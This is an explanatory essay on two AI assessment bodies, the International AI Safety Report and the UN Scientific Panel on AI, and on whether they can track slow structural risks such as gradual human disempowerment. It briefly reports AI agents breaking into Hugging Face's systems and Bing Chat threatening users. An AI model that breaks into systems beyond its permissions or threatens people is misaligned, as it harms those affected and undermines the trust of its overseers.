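# The International AI Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel on AI, and slow structural risk

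## What the assessment bodies are and what slow structural risk means

Two international groups of experts now regularly review the research on artificial intelligence (AI) and report to governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which grew out of a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. Commentators often compare both with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the comparison reflects a hope that repeated reviews of the evidence can keep governments working on a problem that builds up over decades. Some AI researchers think AI poses such a problem because people could gradually lose influence over their economies, states and cultures as machines take over the work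 that these now need from people.

An assessment body is a group of experts with a mandate to review existing research at intervals and report to governments what is known, disputed and unknown. Unlike a regulator, it has no power to make anyone do anything. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its own Panel states that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". An advisory board is more similar, but it serves a particular client and may tell that client what to do. The European Commission has such a board for AI, whose experts serve renewable terms of 24 months and sign declarations of confidentiality. The board held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents of loss of control over AI models. An assessment body also differs from a research programme in that it does not produce new findings, so it has very little to assess if nobody has studied a slow harm.

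The IPCC is the usual model. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Scientists from many countries, most of them unpaid, review the published literature in cycles of several years and report the state of knowledge to governments, whose delegates approve the short summary line by line. The IPCC does no research of its own. People admire it in large part for its persistence through six full rounds of assessment.

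### The International AI Safety Report

The mandate came from the 29 countries, including China and the United States, that took part in the Bletchley summit with the European Union. The summit chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), called for a summary of existing research on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and ruled out new material and policy recommendations. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work.

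The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts and went to a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 and came out in January 2025. The writers stopped work on that edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the writing ended.

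Nine months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". They therefore introduced Key Updates, shorter reports published between full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in November and covered practices for managing risk. In the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as separate topics. One reason they gave was that a narrower Report would complement the UN Panel.

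Over 30 people write the Report, under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, civil society organisations, companies and an Expert Advisory Panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. According to the membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, these members also undertake to promote the findings in their own countries. The writers take up comments where they think it appropriate, and governments have no vote on the text.

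The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the rules of procedure, gave the Chair, Bengio, final authority over the report's scope, choice of writers and content, including the wording. If the advisory panel could not agree, the Chair would decide, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Those rules applied to the first report and its interim version, but the 2026 edition still assigns ultimate responsibility to the Chair.

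One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used the right to dissent in May 2024. Seoighe thought the interim report's tone was excessively negative and that policymakers might discount the report as a result. Seoighe also asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. These are largely matters of slow social change, so the question of whether the Report gives them enough room dates back to the interim report.

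The report's institutional arrangements are provisional. Its secretariat is split between Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. In January 2025 the advisory panel included an official of the US Department of Commerce, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, and the United States is not among them.

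### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis and a shorter history. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, traces it to the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. This temporary group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that the discussion lacked scientific grounding. Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

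The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts on the Scientific Panel on AI, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs. The Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain, so the mandate excludes the use of AI by armed forces, which is one of the ways a state might come to need its citizens less.

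More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates, whom the Assembly had to approve in February 2026, this time without consensus. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on it. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists mostly academics, along with a few people from companies with a stake in the subject, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. All Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest.

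The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, as the Assembly required one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It then had about three months to prepare its first report. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online before the report was published on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

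The Panel's yearly report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in the same resolution. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts at most two days and has no power to regulate. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. The Panel therefore has a guaranteed audience once a year. The International AI Safety Report is presented at AI summits, so it has an audience there only as long as governments keep holding them.

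The Panel's 40 members have full discretion over the content of their findings, which the UN neither reviews nor approves. The Report's procedure lets a named dissenter record an objection, whereas the Panel's members agreed to a "broad consensus" that doesn't require any of them to endorse every point. UN staff help with editing and drafting but answer to the Panel on substance. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions, which Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have made.

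The UN describes the Panel as a standing mechanism, unlike the temporary body that proposed it, but the resolution is less firm about its permanence. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end in February 2029. A body meant to monitor a process lasting decades should have a more secure mandate.

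The two bodies share people as well as a subject. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir belong to the Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Report. Two more Panel members worked on the Report's earlier editions, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee on the advisory panel and Hoda Heidari as a writer. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the same advisory panel. The overlap makes it easier to divide the work sensibly, but it also means that when the two bodies agree, they are not giving two fully independent opinions.

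### Structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, set out the idea of structural risk. Policy discussion at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division drew attention to the person closest to the damage, such as the engineer or the criminal, and away from earlier causes. One of their examples was the railway before the First World War. Some historians hold that railways made the war more likely, without any malfunction or misuse, because they rewarded whichever power mobilised first and so gave every general staff a reason to hurry.

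Structural risk arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single misuse or accident. It can become a crisis within days, as in July 1914. Slow structural risk is the most awkward kind for the assessment bodies, because it produces no incident to investigate and each step may look reasonable to the person who takes it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a slow structural risk in detail. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, even without an AI system plotting to seize power or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Two of the six researchers who wrote it, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later joined the writing group for the 2026 Report.

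Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large social systems serve people as well as they do. People control these systems deliberately to some extent, by voting, striking, boycotting firms and choosing what to buy. But the larger reason, in the paper's view, is that the systems cannot run without people. A firm needs workers and has to pay them, and what the workers buy then influences what other firms produce. Labour has taken around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy depends on people both to do the work and to buy what it produces. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and give them some say. Even regimes and ideologies that did terrible things depended on human participation, and tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs.

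AI could remove the need for human labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. If AI becomes the better substitute across nearly all cognitive work, there may be no such work left. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and household spending would shrink with them unless governments redistributed on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace people with AI. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that do not. AI labour can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people pay social contributions and observe minimum wages, while employers of AI face few such costs. Once a profession looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it and fewer firms pay for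 training, so human skill declines before AI can fully replace it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind need not feel like decline, and growth figures would look excellent. The usual indicators would give no cause for alarm, which partly explains why the problem is awkward for a body that reviews evidence.

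A loss confined to one system might be manageable, since people could use the others to repair it. Voters could make the state protect wages, and public opinion could restrain both firms and governments. The argument depends heavily on the claim that these repairs fail together. Companies that profit from replacing workers have the motive and the money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement, which brings them more money. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens who contribute little. If it can also use AI to influence people's beliefs and behaviour, citizens will find it harder to organise against it. And as AI takes over more artistic creation and even companionship, the culture in which people might form objections also depends less on them.

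The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues is conditional and gives no dates. They cite the long stability of labour's share of income to show how things work now, but that stability also suggests that the process they fear had not yet appeared in that figure. Their argument depends heavily on whether AI will replace people across the board or leave large areas where employers still pay for human work. It also depends on whether people can keep their influence after they stop being useful. Pensioners vote and draw pensions although few employers need them, which suggests that rights and habits have some force of their own, but pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. States that live on oil are a closer test. Political scientists have long suspected that governments with oil money answer less to their citizens, though they still argue about how strong the effect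 is. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has seen a society without this dependence on people, which makes their claim hard to refute or confirm.

For an assessment body, the most important part of the gradual disempowerment argument is that the institutions that would have to respond are among those that would weaken. Each year of delay would therefore reduce their ability to act. Damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, did not make parliaments less responsive to voters, so a government that delayed still had much the same powers, and answered to much the same public, when it finally acted. Both the Report and the UN Panel describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action risks bad policy and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The dilemma is worse than usual here because, by the time the proof arrives, ministers may have less reason to care what happens to the public,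 and the public may have less power to influence them.

### Attention

Even healthy institutions lose interest in problems. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then some event causes public alarm and a burst of confidence that society can fix it. Interest fades as people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, but the problem remains. Downs thought this most likely where a minority bears most of the suffering, where the arrangements that cause it also benefit a majority or a powerful few, and where the subject is undramatic. Gradual disempowerment fits the last two conditions well but the first badly, since it would eventually affect nearly everyone, though perhaps too slightly in any one year for most people to notice. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes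 founded at the height of public concern usually outlive it, and that problems that have been through the cycle tend to get more attention afterwards than those that have not. This is the best reason to think that a permanent assessment body might matter even when nobody is reading its reports.

Three questions about the Report and the UN Panel remain in dispute. The first is whether they deal with gradual disempowerment at all, or only with related subjects such as jobs and the concentration of power. The second is whether experts and governments can agree on diffuse harms, which are spread over so many people and years that each instance is small and hard to trace to a cause. The third is whether, if they can agree, regular reports would bring the problem back to public and political attention each time it faded, as the ozone and climate assessments are said to have done.

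## The case for an assessment body, and the two designs proposed for it

Most of the people who proposed an assessment body for AI between 2023 and 2025 started from the complaint that governments were arguing about what to do before they agreed on the facts. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that lawmakers had a "basic lack of understanding" of the technology they were about to regulate. Experts also disagreed with one another, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues thought in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the disagreement could get worse as AI had more and larger effects. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, the temporary group that recommended what became the UN Panel, wrote in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that the volume of information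 makes hype hard to tell from reality, and that this gives the big AI companies an advantage over policymakers and the public.

A joint report would give every government the same account of what experts know and where they disagree. It would cost less than having each government hire its own specialists, and governments may also find it easier to trust. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, note that many scholars of international relations expect governments to discount scientific information from abroad, because each suspects the others of using it to gain an advantage. A government has less reason for suspicion if its own experts took part. Suleyman and Schmidt also liked the IPCC's limited role, which they thought let it avoid the conflicts of interest a more active body would face.

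One good report would be enough to supply a common account of the facts, but AI changes quickly and that account would go out of date. Suleyman and Schmidt also expected regular reports to provide long-term monitoring and early warning. The Advisory Body expected a yearly survey of risks to help set the agenda when governments met to discuss AI, much as the IPCC's work informs the UN climate conferences.

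Research on how officials make decisions further supports the idea. Clark and colleagues contrast two models. In the first, officials compare the costs and benefits of all their options and welcome new information at any time, so a single thorough report should be enough. In the second, officials are short of time and knowledge, settle for a good enough option, and make policy only when a problem and a possible solution happen to coincide in favourable circumstances. If the second model is more accurate, nobody can predict when that will happen, so an assessment that is published repeatedly is more likely to be available when it does.

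This reasoning seems to apply most strongly to slow harms. A major cyberattack on a power grid would bring ministers together whether or not a report was due. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an event, so a report published on a fixed date could be the only regular occasion for governments to consider it. This point is almost absent from the proposals. Ho and colleagues come closest when they write that some challenges may require international action "before risks materialize", but most of the risks they describe would become visible through an accident or an attack. Extending the argument to slow harms is reasonable as long as the body covers them and somebody reads its reports in years when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The proposals differ considerably in how much room they leave for slow harms.

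### What the proposals asked for

The earliest proposal was the most clearly concerned with slow social change. In May 2023, Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens, Zeynep Tufekci and others called in *Nature* for an intergovernmental panel on emerging information technologies. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023), the panel would represent the interests of UN member states and point out where a lack of transparency left everyone uninformed. It would also encourage research and press regulators to require more openness and auditing. Slow harms can easily go unnoticed when data is missing, so a panel that draws attention to those gaps would be more useful here than one that only summarises published research.

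Two years earlier, Bak-Coleman was the lead author of a paper that asked researchers to treat the study of collective behaviour as a "crisis discipline", like medicine or climate science. The University of Washington (2021) quoted Bak-Coleman's warning that people had adopted technology that changes behaviour worldwide "without a theory of what will happen". Bak-Coleman and the co-authors were concerned that social media and similar technologies had reshaped the flow of information to increase engagement and profit. This is a structural risk because the harm comes from ordinary commercial incentives. However, it covers only part of gradual disempowerment, since people could have excellent information and still lose their economic importance.

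In July 2023, Ho and colleagues described four possible international institutions. One was an assessment body, the Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to assess subjects such as AI's uses in poorer countries, the distribution of its benefits, the effect of regulation on innovation, and capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. These subjects could include slow harms, but the paper is chiefly about accidents and misuse, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It mentions job losses in passing and leaves "distributive impacts" mainly to domestic rules. Dafoe, who had co-written the essay on structural risk, was one of the paper's 11 authors, and it does discuss one structural pressure, that competition between states may discourage them from regulating AI properly.

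Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the Commission would have little research to assess. For its most recent assessment, the IPCC had 234 scientists from 66 countries and could draw on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. Climate science was also an established discipline that had resisted political pressure, and AI risk had no equivalent. The Commission might therefore need to organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a common framework of concepts before it could assess much. Ho and colleagues concluded that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that less formal panels might cope better with rapid technological change. In the same month, the Carnegie Council (2023) published a proposal for a Global AI Observatory, which would cover risks and opportunities and work closely with governments,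 as the IPCC does, but much faster.

In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman and Schmidt turned their idea into a formal proposal with five others, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body of independent experts with stable funding and no power to make policy. It would track what AI systems can do, estimate when they will reach further milestones, and develop measurements where none exist. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information.

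This panel would mainly have dealt with acute dangers. Suleyman and colleagues wanted it to concentrate on safety and security, which they called "the most urgent AI governance challenge", and to leave everything else to other forums. A harm that is never the most urgent in any given year would get little attention under that rule. The earlier newspaper article was slightly more helpful, because its questions for the panel included what AI was being deployed, where and by whom, which anyone studying the replacement of human work would want to know. But a panel that relies on the goodwill of AI companies for its information might find it awkward to report that their ordinary sales were the problem.

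The UN's Advisory Body had much broader ambitions. It recommended a panel of 30 to 50 members from many disciplines, with an initial term of three to five years. The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on how AI could help meet the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments would discuss its work at a policy dialogue twice a year. Member states accepted the principle in the Global Digital Compact, which called for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments", as quoted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the details, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes as arduous. The result was smaller in some respects, with one dialogue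 a year instead of two and optional thematic briefs instead of quarterly digests.

Some of the Advisory Body's concerns were about slow, structural risks. It warned that the development of AI "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale" and that powerful systems could "upend the world of work". But its main worry was that a few countries and companies would leave the rest behind, whereas gradual disempowerment would also affect ordinary people in the countries that came out ahead. The publishing plan was also not ideal for slow harms, since the quarterly digests were about benefits and the extra reports were about new risks. A harm that had grown slightly since the previous year would have had to compete for space in the annual report.

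The last of these proposals was *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who had helped write the first full edition of the Report. The paper distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about it. Bommasani considers the Report the best synthesis available, but argues that no institution is helping researchers settle their disagreements. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, could do so because it attracts people from the whole field, with over 16,000 attending in 2024. Bommasani suggests some inexpensive experiments: a permanent working group, a special category of papers that try to resolve disputes, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

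Bommasani's two worked examples are which tests of AI models policymakers should trust, and whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. Bommasani deliberately chose topics that depend more on technical expertise than on ideology, and did not have slow harms in mind. NeurIPS would be a strange place to settle whether states neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need, because the relevant experts are mostly economists, historians and political scientists. Its surveys could still be useful, because asking the same researchers every year how soon AI will replace most human work would at least show whether opinion was shifting on one of the argument's main premises.

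### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Scholars of environmental policy had already spent years asking why governments use some assessments and ignore others. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) drew on cases as different as North Atlantic fisheries, water management in the United States and El Niño forecasts. It concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to influence decisions.

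They explain salience, credibility and legitimacy with a simple story. Suppose one scientist advises one official. The advice is useful only if it has salience, meaning that it bears on a choice the official faces. A farmer deciding when to plant, for example, needs to know when the rains will start, so a forecast of total rainfall isn't much help. If a second scientist gives different advice, the official has to decide whom to believe. That depends on credibility, or whether the information seems scientifically sound and its source trustworthy. Officials usually can't check the science themselves, so they judge by the experts' reputations and methods. If more officials with different interests are involved, they will also care about legitimacy, or whether the process was fair and took their concerns seriously.

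Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements that people make about an assessment, so readers in London may find a report credible while readers in Nairobi find it illegitimate. Cash and colleagues found that an assessment must reach a threshold on all three, and that excellence in two does not make up for failure in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little effect because it answered questions that did not interest its intended audience, the governments that had joined the biodiversity convention. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because so few of their scientists took part.

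Improving one quality of an assessment can damage another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers become more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect political interference. Keeping officials out protects the science but risks producing answers that officials don't need. One solution is to separate the stages, as an American assessment of climate change did by first asking regional groups what they needed to know and later handing the analysis to experts. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues add in *Information as Influence* that the designers of an assessment can adjust the balance through their rules on who takes part, how they frame the problem and what they cover. The two designs for an AI body differ mainly on these points.

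Salience is especially hard to achieve for slow harms. Cash and colleagues observe that officials often disregard information that comes too early in the life of an issue, but a warning about gradual disempowerment would be most useful early. An assessment body could partly overcome this by connecting the risk to decisions that governments already have to make, such as how to tax companies that employ fewer people.

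### A broad panel under the United Nations

The best argument for a broad UN panel is that it can gain legitimacy in places where a smaller club cannot. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that seven countries had joined all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, including the Bletchley Declaration, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, contrasted the UN Panel, which all 193 UN members had set up, with a G7 summit where heads of state and technology executives sat at the table while the rest of the world looked on. UN members were unanimous on the founding resolution but not in the later vote on the Panel's membership. Even so, no other AI body has had comparable support.

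Breadth also makes the panel's reports more salient to governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that many governments, including those of China and France, worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers. They may take little notice of a report about dangers alone. A broad remit would also let the panel discuss slow harms without anyone first having to prove that wages, taxation or culture are "safety" issues. Members from many countries could notice different ways in which people lose influence. The loss might begin in offices in a country with a large civil service, but show up first in the balance of trade in a country that exports call-centre work.

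Pouget and colleagues would take the design further and have governments join in the writing, as 195 of them do for the IPCC's summary. They say that the negotiation is valuable in itself, partly because the participants go on to work on domestic policy and in other international meetings. A government also finds it harder to disown a sentence it has approved. Pouget and colleagues also considered looser arrangements, such as that of IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. IPBES lets governments approve its summaries in less detail and accepts more kinds of evidence, including indigenous knowledge and reports that have not been peer-reviewed, though a 2019 review suggested that it needed to do more to feed into policy.

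A full IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years. This is a serious drawback in using the IPCC's method to assess the capabilities of new AI models, which change in months, but a less serious one for gradual disempowerment, where the trends that matter might take decades to become clear. A panel could also publish its figures on employment and public finances more often than it negotiates how to interpret them.

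### A narrower report with independent writers

The alternative is a report on the risks of advanced AI, published at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but could not change the answers. Pouget and colleagues wanted such a report to continue the work that Britain had started, with wider international participation and a permanent host.

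Its main strength is credibility. Much of the best research on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals, and companies own much of the evidence. A small group of well-qualified writers can judge unreviewed papers on their merits and talk to the companies directly, which would be hard for a committee of government delegates. The writers can also finish while their material is still current, which makes the report more salient to governments deciding what to do about the newest models.

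Independence may matter more than speed when the harm is slow. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise, and they think statements about uncertain futures are the ones governments are most likely to weaken. Independent writers would be freer to make forecasts and describe scenarios, which the case for gradual disempowerment currently depends on. That case also treats governments as part of the problem, and delegates might be reluctant to approve a statement saying so, whatever the evidence.

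This design loses legitimacy in return. The process Britain started involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and the British government set the procedures by itself. A minister elsewhere could accept every finding in such a report and still think it reflected other countries' priorities. The narrow remit also makes the report less relevant to countries that have little advanced AI of their own but already live with the effects of recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which the report left out.

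### Why one body may not do both jobs

Pouget and colleagues developed their argument from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford held in July 2024. They described an ideal assessment as one that would appear at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data, include people from all over the world and persuade policymakers to accept its findings. They argued that these aims conflict. A broad scope attracts more governments but slows the work and gives them more to disagree about. Strict reliance on peer review excludes the newest evidence. Giving officials more say over the text makes them more willing to act on it but also makes it easier for them to weaken it. A single body would have to compromise on all of these aims and might end up doing nothing well.

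They therefore recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years with governments closely involved, and another organisation would publish a yearly one on advanced AI. The two organisations could share experts, send observers to each other's meetings and sign an agreement under which the UN formally asked for the yearly report and used it in its own work. Neither report should have to wait for the other, because a diplomatic dispute at the UN could then delay both. An outside report can influence the UN even without such an agreement, they argued, citing the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006.

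Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the yearly report, judging their competence, independence, inclusiveness and ability to withstand political disputes. None did well on all four. They rated the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as strong on competence and mixed on the rest. The network of national AI safety institutes seemed the least likely to break down over politics but had the least global membership. The International Science Council, which brings scientific organisations together, was independent and inclusive, but its funding often comes project by project. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

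This is a good argument against giving one team both jobs under one set of rules, but it does not quite prove that two organisations are necessary. A single body could publish a fast technical report and a slow negotiated one through separate groups. Pouget and colleagues considered this and feared that the negotiations would compromise the independence of the technical work. That concern seems fair, but nobody had yet tried the arrangement for AI, so their evidence comes from analogy and the experience of the workshop's participants.

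The General Assembly followed only half of Pouget and colleagues' advice. It gave the UN Panel a broad remit, but it also asked for a report every year and gave governments no power to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The closest precedent is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists report directly to the Assembly. Governments review the committee's drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought that model worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the economics of nuclear technology. AI science is less stable, and the UN Panel's remit includes the economics of AI.

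Gradual disempowerment does not fit easily into this division of labour. It is a hypothesis about highly capable AI and relies on scenarios, so it suits the independent report. But much of the evidence that would support or weaken it concerns employment, tax revenue and politics in many countries, which a broad UN panel is better placed to collect. Each body could reasonably leave the subject to the other, and the Report's narrower scope in 2026 makes that more likely. Pouget and colleagues proposed an agreement on what each side covers, which could prevent this if it mentioned slow harms by name. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a shorter version of their argument, suggests that other groups could produce similar assessments on further pressing subjects. One of these could be devoted to the slow effects of AI on people's influence, but none of the proposals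 from 2023 to 2025 included such a report.

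## The case against relying on assessment bodies

Critics of AI assessment bodies disagree about what is wrong with them. The US government fears that the UN Panel will lead to regulation, while others expect it to change nothing. Some think AI is too unlike the climate for experts to assess it in the same way, and some worry that governments will use the wait for evidence as an excuse not to act. Others doubt that gradual disempowerment is likely, and if they are correct, a panel would be right to leave it out.

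### The comparison with climate science

People who assess AI have much less to work with than climate scientists had when governments founded the IPCC in 1988. Climate scientists had a physical theory of warming that dated from the nineteenth century and thirty years of public carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii, which other laboratories could check. Pouget and colleagues favour international assessments, but they concede that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in the rivalry between states. Nobody systematically collects information about what AI systems can do, and companies own much of the information that exists. Researchers also have no agreed list of dangers, and the Global Observatory notes that a database at MIT had grown to 1,600 AI risks.

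The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, says in *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) that international bodies that seek consensus among many countries are "ill-suited to keep up with rapidly-changing technologies". Countries struggle to cooperate even when they know what is coming, so AEI sees little chance that they would respond well to a surprise.

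The lack of a track record may be a bigger problem than speed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways a reactor's parts can fail and combining the probabilities. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose system that works in open-ended settings. Flood forecasters can compare their models with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and testing a risk model would require the very events it is supposed to help people avoid. The paper covers misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but not the displacement of workers. The difficulty is probably worse for gradual disempowerment, which has no precedent.

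Supporters reply that an assessment body can work much faster than the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups report every six months and that an expert committee use their updates to write the annual report. Participants in the workshop generally wanted important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, to prompt a revision regardless of the schedule. The UN Panel has moved in this direction. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records Bengio telling the General Assembly in June that the Panel would publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. The first, published in September, examined a July incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

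Two months is quick for the UN but slow for anyone deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Harms that develop slowly do not require assessments as fast as release decisions do.

The lack of a tested theory is a harder objection to answer. Climate scientists could use greenhouse physics to estimate roughly how much warming to expect, whereas the case for gradual disempowerment gives a mechanism and a direction but no quantities. A panel should therefore express low confidence in it. But this is a poor reason to have no panel, because governments will make decisions about AI and employment anyway. If only mature sciences were assessed, nobody would review the subjects that officials understand least.

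### Waiting for evidence

If a panel correctly reports that the evidence for some slow harm is weak, officials who would rather not act can cite the experts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the general argument behind this worry. It responds to politicians and researchers who wanted AI policy to meet a high standard of proof, including Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed a bill on advanced AI and said that policy must be "based on empirical evidence and science". David Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

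Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence available at any given time is a biased sample, because some things are much easier to study than others. For example, developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop insulting a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with negative things in ways that are hard to detect. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Past experience can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

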